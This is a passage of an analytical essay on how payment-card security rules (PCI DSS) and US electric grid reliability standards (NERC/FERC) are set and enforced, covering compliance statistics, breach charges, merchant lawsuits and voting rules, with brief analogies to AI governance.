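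The last two figures rest on very few companies. The report doesn't give the number, but its percentages fit a sample of about 34 companies in 2022 and 63 in 2023, of which 11 (32.4 percent) and 9 (14.3 percent) would have been compliant. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, the true rate for 2022 could plausibly have been anywhere from about 19 to 49 percent. The sample wasn't random, because the reports came from six assessor firms, including Verizon. Verizon doesn't know what share of the world's assessments these reports represent and writes that "bias undoubtedly exists." The data also leave out the great majority of merchants, who only fill in a questionnaire.

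The full-compliance rate is also all or nothing, so a company with one lapsed control counts the same as a company with fifty. Verizon also publishes the average share of required controls that assessors found missing. That average fell from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 4.5 percent in 2023, even though the full-compliance rate halved over the same period.

An interim report is also a draft, so the company can still fix the gaps before its final assessment. A rate of 14.3 percent means that most companies had fallen out of compliance in some way since their last annual check, not that 86 percent failed the new one. Verizon complains that many took a "fire and forget" approach to their controls. The weakest area in every year from 2014 to 2023 was the requirement to test systems and networks regularly, which includes the scans. Fewer than half of the companies met it in full in 2023.

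Verizon's 2018 report found that compliance had fallen in 2017. In *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, the PCI Security Standards Council's chief technology officer said that the council has no view into the survey's results.

### The assessor's customer

A merchant chooses its assessor and its scanning company, and can choose different ones the next year. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanning company might therefore earn more, while a strict one might lose customers who are tired of failing. Their experiment doesn't show that this happened. The services that passed a badly flawed shop may instead have been lazy or badly designed, and price had no obvious connection with strictness. The researchers were fairly hopeful that the problem could be fixed, because a single council approves all the official scanning companies and could tighten the requirements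 for all of them at once.

In 2016, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, ordered nine firms, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon, to explain how they carry out PCI DSS assessments (FTC, 2016). The agency used its power to demand information for a study, and the orders didn't accuse the firms of wrongdoing. According to Alston & Bird's *FTC Announces Study of PCI DSS Assessment Companies*, each firm had to report how many assessments it did a year, what percentage of its clients it found compliant and how much it earned from the work. Each also had to hand over at least two assessments from 2015.

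The orders also covered other services the firms sold, such as forensic investigations after a breach. Veltsos (2016), writing on an IBM security blog, noted that the firms had to explain how they handled conflicts of interest between assessing a client and selling it other services. Verizon, for example, assesses merchants, investigates breaches and publishes the best-known figures on compliance.

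The acquirer, which receives the assessor's report, also has a conflict of interest. It earns money from the merchant's card sales and may not want to risk losing the account by being strict. Because the card brands penalize missing reports, the acquirer has a reason to want a report that finds the merchant compliant, but much less reason to check whether it is accurate. The volume also makes close review difficult. Rahaman and colleagues doubt that banks and card brands properly examine millions of scan results and questionnaires every quarter, and the council told them that banks and card brands need automatic tools to do so.

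### Card rules compared with data protection laws

Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, argue that weak enforcement is the problem. They compare PCI DSS with HIPAA, the US health data law, and with two European Union laws, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the GDPR on personal data. PCI DSS comes last by a wide margin and has the smallest maximum fines.

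| Rules | "Success rate" | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | 32% | Companies with every control in place at Verizon's 2022 interim check |
| HIPAA | 92% | A formula based on how few organizations the regulator penalized |
| NIS2 | 70% | EU countries expected to have put the directive into national law by the end of 2025 |
| GDPR | 87% | The same penalty formula as for HIPAA |

These four numbers measure different things. Park and Hastings had no direct figures on compliance with HIPAA and the GDPR, so they divided the number of penalties in a year by the number of organizations under the law, multiplied the result by 10,000 and subtracted the product from one. HIPAA's regulator issued 22 penalties in 2022 among an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organizations, which gives a success rate of about 92 percent. Under this formula, a regulator that never punished anyone would have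 a success rate of 100 percent, and stricter enforcement would lower the rate. The multiplier is also arbitrary. Using 1,000 would raise HIPAA's rate to 99 percent, and using 100,000 would lower the GDPR's to minus 34 percent.

The NIS2 figure describes governments, and Park and Hastings based it on a projection that 19 of the 27 member states would pass the necessary laws. Only 8 had done so by May 2025. The PCI DSS figure comes from the strictest of the four tests, since a single missing control counts as failure.

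Even if the numbers are accurate, they wouldn't show that bigger penalties cause better compliance. There are only four cases, and they differ in subject, age and the kinds of organizations they cover. HIPAA has the highest compliance rate, although its maximum fines are tiny compared with those of the GDPR and NIS2. Park and Hastings attribute this to its other sanctions, including public disclosure and prison. That may be right, but it would mean that the size of the fine doesn't explain HIPAA's high rate. Their table of penalties also leaves out the harshest one in the card system, the loss of the ability to take cards. They set out to ask whether weak enforcement causes low compliance with PCI DSS, but in their abstract they claim only a "positive association," which the data don't really support either.

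Their two recommendations don't depend on the numbers. They want the public to know which merchants comply, so that shoppers can avoid those that don't, and they want an independent body to take over monitoring from the acquirers. The argument for an independent monitor is stronger, because the merchant is a customer of its assessor, its scanning company and its bank, and any of them could lose the merchant's business by finding too many problems.

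## Fines, breach costs and lawsuits in the card system

A merchant that neglects PCI DSS can face two charges from the card brands. One is a fine for breaking the rules, which can apply even if no card data is stolen. The other applies after a theft of card data and covers part of what the theft cost the banks that issued the cards. The brands bill the acquirer for both, and the acquirer usually passes them on to the merchant. Press reports tend to call both charges fines. In the best-documented case, the charge for the banks' costs was more than a thousand times the fine for breaking the rules.

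### The fines

Park and Hastings write that industry sources usually put fines at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, and that the PCI Security Standards Council discloses no official schedule. Mastercard publishes its own schedule in *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), where the maximum fine depends on how many violations occur in a calendar year.

| Violation in the year | Level 1 and 2 merchants | Level 3 merchants |
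|---|---|---|
| First | Up to $25,000 | Up to $10,000 |
| Second | Up to $50,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| Third | Up to $100,000 | Up to $40,000 |
| Fourth | Up to $200,000 | Up to $80,000 |

Four violations would therefore cost a large merchant at most $375,000 in a year. The schedule has no row for the smallest merchants. Cannon and McCormack found the same maximums in Mastercard's rules of July 2009, so inflation has been reducing the real value of these fines for more than fifteen years. Visa's rules at that time allowed fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation within twelve months, up to $100,000 for a second, and any amount Visa chose for later ones. Visa apparently counted the violations of all of an acquirer's merchants together, so a big bank could have quickly reached the point where the fines had no set limit.

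After a breach, Mastercard may also fine the acquirer up to $100,000 for each PCI requirement the merchant broke, depending partly on what the acquirer knew and intended. An acquirer that doesn't follow the procedures for handling a breach risks fines of up to $25,000 a day.

### From a stolen card to a bill

The card companies sometimes detect a breach before the merchant does. If many cards with fraudulent charges were used earlier at the same restaurant, the companies have an obvious reason to suspect a breach there. Cannon and McCormack objected that this kind of statistical evidence, together with any finding that the merchant had broken PCI DSS, could be enough to hold the merchant responsible.

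Under Mastercard's current rules, an acquirer must report a known or suspected breach within 24 hours and hand over the exposed card numbers within 72. Mastercard can also require a forensic investigator from an approved firm, and neither the acquirer nor the merchant may change the substance of the findings. The card brand then alerts the issuing banks, which watch the accounts for fraud or replace the cards. InfoLawGroup's *VISA Phases Out the Account Data Compromise Recovery (ADCR) Process* (2013) says merchants should take the investigation seriously because the investigator determines when the thieves had access, and every card used in that period may count toward the bill.

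Visa's recovery program, which it revised in 2012, pays the issuing banks only if the merchant violated PCI DSS or Visa's PIN rules in a way that could have allowed the theft. If the investigator finds no such violation, the banks get nothing through the program, so money depends on the old argument about whether a breached company was really compliant. Mastercard treats compliance as a reason for leniency. It may reduce or cancel the charge if an approved assessor confirms that the merchant complied at the time of the breach, but it also considers other evidence, such as whether reasonable precautions could have prevented the theft.

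Small breaches fall outside both programs. In 2015, Visa raised its minimum to 30,000 accounts and $300,000 in total recoveries, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Mastercard's minimum for recovering the cost of new cards was 30,000 accounts in 2017 and is now 50,000.

### One million exposed cards

Mastercard's *Account Data Compromise User Guide* (2017) contains the most detailed published formula, which has one part for replacing and monitoring cards and another for fraud.

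For the first part, Mastercard multiplies the number of exposed cards by a rate that depends on the type of card and the size of the issuing bank, with small banks getting more per card. Mastercard leaves out cards that appeared in another breach alert in the previous 180 days, then subtracts 10 percent because some of the cards would have expired soon anyway.

For the second part, Mastercard adds up the counterfeit fraud that banks reported on the exposed cards. It subtracts the fraud that would normally have occurred on those cards, based on the year before, and the fraud on cards that another breach had recently exposed. It then takes off 5 percent for money the banks recover by disputing individual payments.

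Suppose thieves copy the magnetic-stripe data of one million Mastercard chip cards at a retailer's tills. Large banks issued 700,000 of the cards, medium-sized banks 200,000 and small banks 100,000. All these banks take part in the program, and no card appeared in another recent alert. The thieves counterfeit 1 percent of the cards and spend an average of $400 on each. Normal fraud on the million cards would have been $400,000. These fraud figures are invented, but the rates below are Mastercard's from 2017 for chip cards without contactless payment.

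| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cards from large banks | 700,000 × $3.75 | $2,625,000 |
| Cards from medium-sized banks | 200,000 × $5.00 | $1,000,000 |
| Cards from small banks | 100,000 × $7.25 | $725,000 |
| Deduction for expiring cards | 10% of $4,350,000 | −$435,000 |
| **Replacement and monitoring** | | **$3,915,000** |
| Counterfeit fraud | 10,000 × $400 | $4,000,000 |
| Normal fraud | | −$400,000 |
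| Deduction for disputed payments | 5% of $3,600,000 | −$180,000 |
| **Fraud recovery** | | **$3,420,000** |
| **Total** | | **$7,335,000** |

The first subtotal is fairly solid. At the rates Alston & Bird reported for Visa in 2015, a million Visa chip cards in the same mix would come to about $4.2 million before deductions. The second subtotal could be far higher or lower, depending on how quickly the banks block the cards. If the data came from an online shop and consisted only of card numbers, expiry dates and verification codes, Mastercard would charge nothing for fraud. Its 2025 rules keep much the same steps for replacement costs but let Mastercard set the rate per card "from time to time."

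The 2017 guide also let Mastercard cap each part of the bill for merchants in its two lowest levels at 5 to 20 percent of their yearly Mastercard sales. In Mastercard's example, the cap reduced a charge of $39,000 to $2,500 for a merchant with sales of $50,000.

### Which payment deters

The $7.3 million bill for a breach of a million cards is about twenty times Mastercard's maximum fines for four violations in a year, which total $375,000. However, most merchants can expect to avoid a large breach in a given year, but one that ignores its paperwork can expect a fine. The maximum fines equal about 5 percent of the breach bill. They are therefore the larger expected cost if neglecting security raises a merchant's yearly risk of such a breach by less than five percentage points.

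A merchant can avoid the fines by filing the right documents, and a weak assessment or a careless questionnaire may be enough. The breach charge rises with the number of cards stolen, which also gives merchants a reason to hold less data. For a company that handles millions of cards, the breach charge is probably the stronger reason to spend money on security, and the fines are mostly a way of getting reports filed. A corner shop has less to fear from either, though it could still have to pay for an investigation or lose the ability to take cards.

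Breach charges can reach tens of millions of dollars. Mintz's *Target to Settle Data Breach Claims of Visa Card Issuers* (2015) reported that the retailer would pay up to $67 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. An earlier $19 million settlement with Mastercard had collapsed that May because it needed approval from banks that had issued at least 90 percent of the affected cards, and too few agreed. The Visa settlement didn't need the banks' approval.

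Park and Hastings put the maximum PCI DSS penalty at $1.2 million a year, counting only the monthly fines, and compare it with the billions that European regulators could in theory demand from a company the size of Meta. Target's Visa settlement alone was worth up to 56 times that maximum, so the comparison greatly understates what a large merchant can lose under the card rules.

Target also paid US states $18.5 million, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Tennessee Joins $18.5 Million Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach*. The states got much less money than the Visa banks, but their settlement also required Target to hire an independent security assessor and separate its card data from the rest of its network.

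Even these sums don't cover all of the issuing banks' losses. Mastercard describes its payments as partial reimbursement, and in 2017 a North American bank had to pay between $2,500 and $100,000 a year to be eligible for them. A participating bank also had to give up its right to sue over the breach, but regained it if the acquirer refused to accept Mastercard's final figure.

### A restaurant and a shoe retailer

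Merchants have challenged these charges in court. Cisero's, a restaurant in Park City, Utah, made claims in a Utah state court in 2011, according to The Green Sheet's *Visa faces challenges to breach fines* (2013). The security writer Bruce Schneier described it as the first known case to challenge the heart of the PCI system. According to his summary of the complaint in *PCI Lawsuit* (2012), the owners alleged that the card industry changed its rules without notice and fined merchants without proving that a breach or fraud had occurred, and that merchants had no meaningful chance to dispute a claim before the money was gone.

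Readers who discussed the court papers under Schneier's post wrote that Cisero's had hired two investigators from the card companies' list, and that neither found evidence of a breach, though they did find violations of the standard. The restaurant also claimed that its original contract had no data security terms, and that the card companies added them later in rules it had never been able to read. If this is accurate, Cisero's paid for an unproven theft under terms it had never seen, but these are one side's allegations, reported secondhand.

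Genesco, a retailer of shoes and sports clothing, had the money to take a similar argument further. The Green Sheet reports that in December 2010 criminals intercepted unencrypted card data on its way from Genesco to its banks. In June 2011 Visa fined each of Genesco's two acquiring banks $5,000, according to eWeek. In January 2013 it charged them another $12 million and $1.3 million, approximately, and the banks took the money from Genesco. The breach charges were about 1,300 times the fines. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Amended Memorandum* puts the total at just under $13.3 million.

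Genesco sued Visa that March. It had no contract with Visa, so it first got Wells Fargo, the larger of its two acquirers, to transfer its claims against Visa. As BakerHostetler's *Visa Loses Motion to Dismiss in Genesco Case* recounts, Genesco made three main arguments:

- It hadn't violated PCI DSS, because the standard didn't require merchants to encrypt card data while sending it for authorization.
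- The forensic evidence showed that the attack hadn't compromised any accounts.
- Visa hadn't shown that the charge matched any real loss, which made it a penalty that courts shouldn't enforce.

Visa asked the court to dismiss part of the case, and the judge refused on July 18, 2013 (Law360, *Genesco Inc. v. Visa, Inc. et al*). Genesco brought one of the surviving claims under California's unfair competition law. ZwillGen's *Allegations That PCI Fines Violate Public Policy Survive Summary Judgement* quotes the court's reasoning that a charge without a factual basis "impacts retail transactions involving consumers, retail merchants and other banks." Despite that title, the ruling was on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision meant only that Genesco could try to prove them.

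Genesco then asked the court to rule that California law barred the charges. Mondaq's *Genesco Testing Legality of Visa's Fine for Lack of PCI Compliance* reports that Genesco argued Visa meant the charges to punish rather than compensate, and that Visa's internal documents supported this. The two sides also fought over records of fraud on the affected cards before and after the breach, which would help show whether the attack had caused any losses.

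The dispute seems to have ended in a settlement. In its results for the year to January 28, 2017, Genesco (2017) reported a gain of $8.9 million on "network intrusion expenses" from settling a lawsuit. The company didn't name the other side, but the lawsuit was most likely the Visa case. If so, Genesco recovered about two-thirds of what Visa had taken, which suggests that Visa saw a real risk of losing. But a settlement sets no precedent, so other merchants still couldn't cite a ruling on whether such charges are lawful.

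A court would probably treat the two kinds of payment differently, because it would ask whether a charge compensates for a loss or only punishes. A charge based on the cost of new cards and on fraud above the normal level looks like compensation, even if the estimate is rough. Mastercard's $100,000 for each broken requirement looks much more like punishment, since it is not tied to anyone's loss.

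### The money moves first

In the card system, a merchant can lose the money before anyone has proved a loss in court, whereas in an ordinary contract dispute the party claiming the loss has to sue and prove it before collecting. Digital Transactions' *Retailer Genesco Sues Visa To Recover $13 Million in Disputed PCI Fines* notes that the acquirers had already taken the money from Genesco's merchant accounts when Genesco sued. Genesco then had to prove that it didn't owe $13.3 million, and it went without the money for at least three years. A company with sales of around $3 billion a year can survive that, but a restaurant may not, and it would also need its bank's help to sue over a contract that it never signed.

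Appeals inside the system offer little protection. Under Mastercard's 2017 guide, an acquirer had 30 days to appeal the amount, for a $500 fee, but Mastercard would only consider an argument that Mastercard had broken its own rules. An acquirer that accepted the amount had to promise not to sue and obtain the same promise from the merchant. Under the 2025 rules, Mastercard's decisions about whether a breach occurred and who was responsible are "conclusive" in nearly all cases.

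Mastercard has also prepared for lawsuits like Genesco's. Its 2025 rules let it take back what it has paid to the issuing banks until all claims against it over the breach are settled. If a merchant wins its money back, the banks may have to return their share.

There is a reasonable case for collecting from the merchant before disputes are resolved. A breach can affect thousands of issuing banks, each with a small loss that would be expensive to prove in court, and the merchant might go bankrupt before they finished. A formula and a direct debit get some money to all of them. This justifies taking the money quickly, but not letting the card brand decide whether the merchant owed it. The brands could hold disputed sums in a separate account and let an independent arbitrator decide. That would protect the banks if the merchant went bankrupt, and the merchant if the brand made a mistake.

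### A private standard in Nevada law

Nevada instead wrote the card standard into a statute, which passed in 2009 and took effect on January 1, 2010. Cannon and McCormack call it the first law of its kind in the nation and say it required merchants and payment processors to protect card data by following PCI DSS. Under the law, a business that meets the latest version of the standard isn't liable for damages after a breach, unless the breach resulted from gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

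Nevada's law refers to the latest version of PCI DSS, so a private council in which the state has no vote can change what the law requires. This keeps the law current without new legislation. It also lets the card brands add to Nevada businesses' legal duties by revising their own document.

The protection from damages depends, like Visa's recovery program, on whether the business was complying when the breach happened, and investigators rarely conclude that it was. The law may still help a merchant when nobody can connect the breach to a violation. It also moves the dispute to court, where a judge independent of the card brands decides whether the merchant complied.

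Cannon and McCormack oppose the card brands' fines but praised Nevada for setting its liability rules openly. They pointed out that even Nevada hadn't created fines for violating PCI DSS and had only made businesses potentially liable for the damage a breach caused.

### The chip rule

It is hard to tell whether all this has reduced fraud. Park and Hastings write that studies have shown PCI DSS to be effective, but they cite only a 2023 master's thesis and a 2013 book chapter, which is little evidence for a standard more than twenty years old. A good test would compare similar merchants with and without the rules, but almost every merchant that takes cards must follow them, so there is no obvious comparison group. Card technology has also changed a great deal over the same period.

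The biggest of those changes in the United States came with a new rule about who pays for counterfeit cards. Suppose a thief copies stolen magnetic-stripe data onto a fake card and buys an $800 television. Until 2015, the bank that issued the real card generally absorbed the loss. Since the liability shift that year, the loss has fallen on whichever side hadn't adopted chips. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop's terminal could only read the stripe, the bank can charge the $800 back to the shop's side. If the bank hadn't issued a chip card, it bears the loss.

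Nobody has to audit the shop to apply this rule, because the payment record shows how the terminal read the card. Mastercard uses codes in the same records to work out which cards have chips. A favorable report from a friendly assessor can't help a shop whose terminal doesn't read chips. A shop that refuses to upgrade also pays in proportion to the fraud that its old terminal lets through.

Mastercard built the same incentive into its breach charges. If at least 75 percent of a North American merchant's transactions go through chip terminals, Mastercard halves the charge for replacing cards, and at 95 percent it waives the charge. The merchant must also meet other conditions, such as not having stored the most sensitive card data. In the example above, the $3.9 million charge would fall to just under $2 million or to nothing. Mastercard also put pressure on the banks by refusing, from 2017,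 to reimburse them for cards with only a magnetic stripe. It later offered merchants similar reductions for replacing card numbers with substitute codes.

Mastercard also reduces the fraud part of the breach bill by leaving out fraud that an issuing bank could charge to a shop without a chip terminal. If three-quarters of the extra fraud in the example were excluded this way, the fraud recovery would fall from $3.42 million to $855,000. This would shift some of the loss from the retailer that leaked the data to the shops that accepted the fake cards.

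The chip rule therefore can't replace PCI DSS, because it gives the retailer no new reason to keep thieves out of its computers. It also depends on losses that banks can measure in dollars and trace to a particular terminal. A thief who copies a frontier developer's model weights can use them without leaving any such record, so a similar rule for AI would have few losses to assign.

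## How voluntary grid rules became federal law

The card brands could impose PCI DSS because merchants needed their networks. No company had similar power over American utilities, and the electricity industry's reliability rules stayed voluntary until 2007. NERC, which wrote the rules, was among those asking Congress to make them mandatory.

### Rules that ran on peer pressure

On November 9, 1965, a blackout cut off power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. An informal committee of utilities had been writing operating guides since 1962, but nobody had to follow them. In 1967 Congress considered a bill to create a national council on power coordination. The bill failed, but according to NERC's *Milestones*, a timeline of its standards, it prompted the industry to set up its own council. That council, NERC, began work on June 1, 1968.

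The early system relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), in which two FERC lawyers give their own views. Self-interest had limits because a utility that cut back on trimming trees kept all the savings but shared the risk with everyone connected to it.

After a blackout in New York City in 1977, Congress let the federal government propose voluntary reliability standards, but the government never proposed any. In 1987 NERC began to separate what utilities "shall" do from what they "should" do, but it could enforce neither. After two blackouts in the West in 1996, some utilities there signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain rules. The card brands used the same method, but they had leverage that was missing here, because a utility that didn't want to pay fines could decline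 to sign.

### Why NERC asked for a law

NERC's board first said in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory. In 1997 a Department of Energy task force and an independent panel formed by NERC both concluded that this would take an act of Congress. Both were worried about competition, because electricity had long been a business of local monopolies and rival sellers were now gaining access to the transmission lines. A monopoly can spend money on reliability and recover it from its customers, but a company in a competitive market may lose sales to a rival that spends less.

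NERC redesigned itself on the model of the securities industry's self-regulatory organizations. First and Faugust list the National Association of Securities Dealers as one example. The association later became part of FINRA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have now taken as their model.

NERC also led the drafting of the law. On February 1, 1999, its board approved a text supported by investor-owned utilities, public power companies, rural cooperatives, large industrial customers and the energy trader Enron. The hardest arguments had been about the powers of regional bodies and the balance between the states and the federal government. Members of Congress put the text into several broader bills to restructure the electricity industry, but none passed.

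Companies lobbied for a law that could fine them up to $1 million a day, partly because peer pressure hadn't solved the weak-link problem. A law would also put the same costs on their competitors. And NERC's text let the industry write the standards, which probably looked better than waiting for Congress to give the job to a federal agency after the next big blackout.

Power companies also had less reason than most businesses to fear the expense. A government commission approves a regulated utility's rates and normally lets it recover reasonable costs through them. If a utility with two million customers spends $10 million on new controls, it can ask to add about $5 to each customer's bill. FERC was already letting utilities recover some reliability spending before 2005, according to its *Reliability Primer* (2024). First and Faugust don't list cost recovery among the industry's reasons for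 wanting the law, but it probably made mandatory rules easier to accept. The law also lets NERC charge its running costs to electricity users.

Companies aren't guaranteed to recover their compliance costs, however. When FERC approved cold-weather standards for power plants in 2023, some companies argued that the rules shouldn't take effect until there was a way to recover the costs. FERC answered that its job under the reliability law was to judge whether a standard improved reliability, and that plant owners could seek recovery in a separate proceeding. Independent generators that sell at market prices face the most risk, because they have no cost-based rate to raise.

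Fines are harder to pass on to customers than the cost of compliance. In 2008 FERC refused to let regional grid operators charge fines to their customers automatically, according to a history by the law firm Troutman. FERC reasoned that automatic recovery would weaken the operators' incentive to comply, and told them to ask for recovery case by case.

### August 14, 2003

The blackout that finally led Congress to act started in Ohio and spread through Ontario, New York and New England. About 50 million people lost power, and economic losses were roughly $10 billion. A joint US-Canadian task force found that companies had violated NERC's reliability standards, which were still voluntary, and that the violations had contributed directly to the blackout.

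Engineers sum up the causes of the 2003 blackout as trees, tools and training. When a power line touches a tree, it shuts off, and its load shifts to other lines, which may then overload. Operators can stop the failure from spreading if they see it in time, but in 2003 they lacked adequate alarms and other tools for monitoring the grid. They also lacked the training to react quickly and warn neighboring operators. NERC's report on the blackout found that investigators had identified the same problems after earlier blackouts. Some utilities had not fixed these problems even though they knew about them.

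The task force's first recommendation, in April 2004, was to make the reliability standards mandatory and enforceable. Mandatory standards might not have prevented the blackout, since companies break mandatory rules too. Trees have knocked out lines since then, and the worst of these failures, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers, but none has cascaded across the grid as in 2003. First and Faugust leave open whether the mandatory standards or "sheer luck" prevented a repeat. Major blackouts still hit Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011, and in both cases operators again didn't know enough about what was happening on the grid.

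### From statute to enforceable rules

The Energy Policy Act became law on August 8, 2005, two years after the blackout. It added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act, using NERC's 1999 text almost word for word. The industry had agreed on that draft more than six years earlier, but Congress had not enacted it. The blackout created political pressure to act, and the draft meant that Congress didn't have to design a system from scratch.

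NERC had meanwhile turned its old policies and guides into 90 measurable, voluntary standards, which took effect in April 2005. On July 20, 2006, FERC certified NERC as the national "electric reliability organization," the one body that may write and enforce these standards under Section 215.

By 2007 NERC had 107 standards ready for review. That March, FERC approved 83 of them and asked for more information about the other 24. It also told NERC to improve 56 of the 83. The approved standards took effect on June 4, and from June 18 companies could be penalized for breaking them, according to Hydro-Québec's *Evolution of the mandatory standards framework in the United States*.

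In January 2008, FERC approved the first eight CIP standards in Order 706 and required 106 changes. The standards covered subjects from identifying critical computers to recovering after an attack.

### Who writes and who decides

Section 215 covers the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, including city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives that FERC otherwise mostly doesn't regulate. It excludes local distribution lines, and no standard may require a company to build new power plants or transmission lines.

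A recent example is a set of standards for large data centers, which can destabilize the grid by disconnecting suddenly. It has gone through the usual steps unusually fast:

1. NERC's Standards Committee, which represents the industry, opens a project. It opened this one on March 16, 2026.
2. A drafting team writes the text. Its members are traditionally volunteers from companies that will have to comply. For data centers, NERC added an advisory group that included companies the rules would cover for the first time.
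3. The industry comments and votes. NERC's draft criteria in April covered sites with a computing load of at least 20 megawatts. The standards that passed the final ballot apply only from 50 megawatts, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*.
4. NERC's board of trustees decides whether to adopt the standard. The law requires NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates.
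5. NERC files the standard with FERC, and it becomes binding in the United States only if FERC approves it. NERC filed its data center proposal in November, as Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported.

These standards concern grid stability and do not cover the protection of model weights. But NERC lists critical infrastructure protection among the subjects it may address for data centers in a later phase.

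FERC may approve a standard if it finds it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest." Otherwise it sends the standard back to NERC. FERC can't change the text itself. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard would affect competition. FERC reads that duty narrowly, as applying only when NERC explains its technical reasoning.

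FERC can also order NERC to submit a new or revised standard that addresses a specific problem. It did this for data centers on July 16, 2026, when NERC's project was already under way, according to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026).

FERC relies much more on ordering improvements to standards than on rejecting them. By 2025 it had sent back only three proposed standards, a few interpretations and a definition. It prefers to approve a standard, so that companies have to start following it, and order improvements at the same time. Between January 2007 and March 2016 it issued 819 instructions about standards. When one commenter objected that Congress hadn't given FERC a power of conditional approval, FERC replied that it was using two separate powers at once, one to approve standards and one to order changes.

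Power companies complained that these instructions were so detailed that FERC was in effect writing the standards. FERC replied that NERC could always propose a different solution if it worked equally well. NERC still had to respond to every order. The option to propose alternatives did limit FERC's power, though the limit must have seemed theoretical to NERC in its first years. The 2007 order alone contained more than 330 instructions, and working through them took up most of NERC's standards program.

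### How an 80 percent majority can lose

NERC doesn't simply count the votes in an industry ballot. Each voter belongs to one of ten segments, such as generators, large customers or government bodies. NERC works out the share in favor within each segment and then averages those shares. The standard needs an average of at least two-thirds. In symbols, if *y* is the number of yes votes in a segment, *n* is the number of no votes, and every segment has enough voters to carry full weight, the score is:

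score = average of *y* / (*y* + *n*) over all segments

Suppose four segments have 40 voters each and like a proposed standard, while six have ten voters each and mostly dislike it.

| Segments | Voters in each | In favor in each | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four large segments | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Six small segments | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Of the 220 voters, 176 (80 percent) are in favor, but the score is (4 × 95 + 6 × 40) / 10, or 62 percent, so the standard fails. If instead all the voters in the small segments and only 20 percent of those in the large ones were in favor, the standard would score 68 percent and pass with the support of just 92 of the 220 voters. The weighting stops the most numerous kind of company from writing the rules for everyone else, but it also gives small segments considerable blocking power.

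Draft standards can be voted down, sometimes repeatedly. NERC revised its standard on the physical security of major substations after finding that companies were inconsistent in how they decided which substations were critical. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), a set of board papers, the first draft received 11.67 percent approval in 2024, and the next two received 47.37 and 57.27 percent. The fourth passed the two-thirds threshold in May 2026 with 79.21 percent.

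Opponents can use repeated ballots to weaken a standard, but this drafting team did not concede every point. To save money, some companies wanted a longer interval between assessments for those with no critical substations, 60 months instead of 36. The team kept the 36 months, and the standard still passed.

A cybersecurity standard in the same papers received 84.33 percent approval on its first ballot. It was drafted in response to a FERC order with a deadline, which may have helped, but it also made a narrower change to an existing standard.

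### When the voters refuse

Because the industry voted on NERC's standards, it was unclear under Section 215 what would happen if voters rejected a standard that FERC had ordered. In March 2010 FERC complained that by "balloting down" a draft, voters had stalled a change it had ordered. After three years, NERC had dealt with only about 15 percent of the instructions in the 2007 order. FERC told NERC to change its rules so that a ballot could no longer block a response to a FERC order. NERC and several trade associations objected that this would let FERC dictate the content of standards, and FERC rejected their appeal.

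NERC responded with rules, which FERC approved in 2011, that give its board three options if the normal process doesn't produce a draft that answers a FERC order. The board can return the draft to the Standards Committee with instructions. It can call a technical conference and hold another ballot, in which 60 percent is enough. Or it can tell the committee or NERC's staff to write a draft that complies. The invented standard above, which scored 62 percent, would fail an ordinary ballot but pass the board's ballot.

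The board didn't use these powers until 2024. FERC had set a deadline for standards on wind, solar and battery plants, some of which had been disconnecting during brief disturbances on the grid. One draft failed several ballots because companies disagreed about exemptions for existing plants whose hardware would be extremely expensive to make compliant. NERC held a technical conference and revised the draft, which passed the next ballot, so the board never had to override anyone. The board used the same powers again in 2025 for cold-weather standards.

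In 2023 FERC approved a further change that lets NERC's board direct the development of a standard in extraordinary circumstances, even without a FERC order. NERC also dropped a requirement to keep its standards process accredited by the American National Standards Institute, which sets norms for how voluntary standards bodies reach agreement.

The industry votes on both the standards and changes to the standards process. One set of process changes passed by 183 votes to 7 after an earlier attempt failed, according to RTO Insider's *NERC’s Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot*.

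### The reform that hasn't happened yet

NERC is planning a larger overhaul but hasn't changed the ballot yet. Its board accepted a task force's recommendations in February 2026, and staff expect to present the new rules for a board vote in spring 2027. NERC says the present segments will stay in place until then. FERC must also approve changes to NERC's rules.

One reason for the reform is that the current process struggles to keep up with new risks. In *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, Henry, chief engineer of the body that enforces NERC standards in Texas, mentions a history of trouble keeping pace with cybersecurity and technology.

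The reform would keep the two-thirds threshold and the weighting by segment, according to *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing*, a blog post by Shockley, a consultant to power companies. Most of the debate would move to the comment periods, which would include nonbinding straw polls. A single 30-day ballot would then confirm the result, and a standard that failed could have at most one more ballot. Only members who had taken part in a comment period could vote.

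The reform would, however, redistribute voting power. NERC proposes to merge the segments for large and small customers into one, and those for generators and electricity marketers into another. If the number of segments doesn't otherwise change, there will be eight instead of ten. Customers' combined share of the vote would then fall from 20 percent to 12.5 percent, as would the combined share of generators and marketers. The share of each other segment would rise from 10 percent to 12.5 percent.

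NERC's staff would also write the first draft of each standard, with help from AI tools and mandatory human checks, and industry experts would then refine it. Shockley worries that the standards will reflect less of the operators' practical judgment, because reviewers tend to respond to what is in a draft and overlook what is missing. WIRAB (2026), an advisory body for the western states and provinces, supports the reform but warns NERC against giving up technical rigor for speed.

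### Companies voting on their own rules

The obvious complaint about this system is that power companies vote on rules that will cost them money. Customers and government bodies also have votes, but few households probably follow ballots on substation security. PCI DSS has the opposite problem, since merchants have no vote on it.

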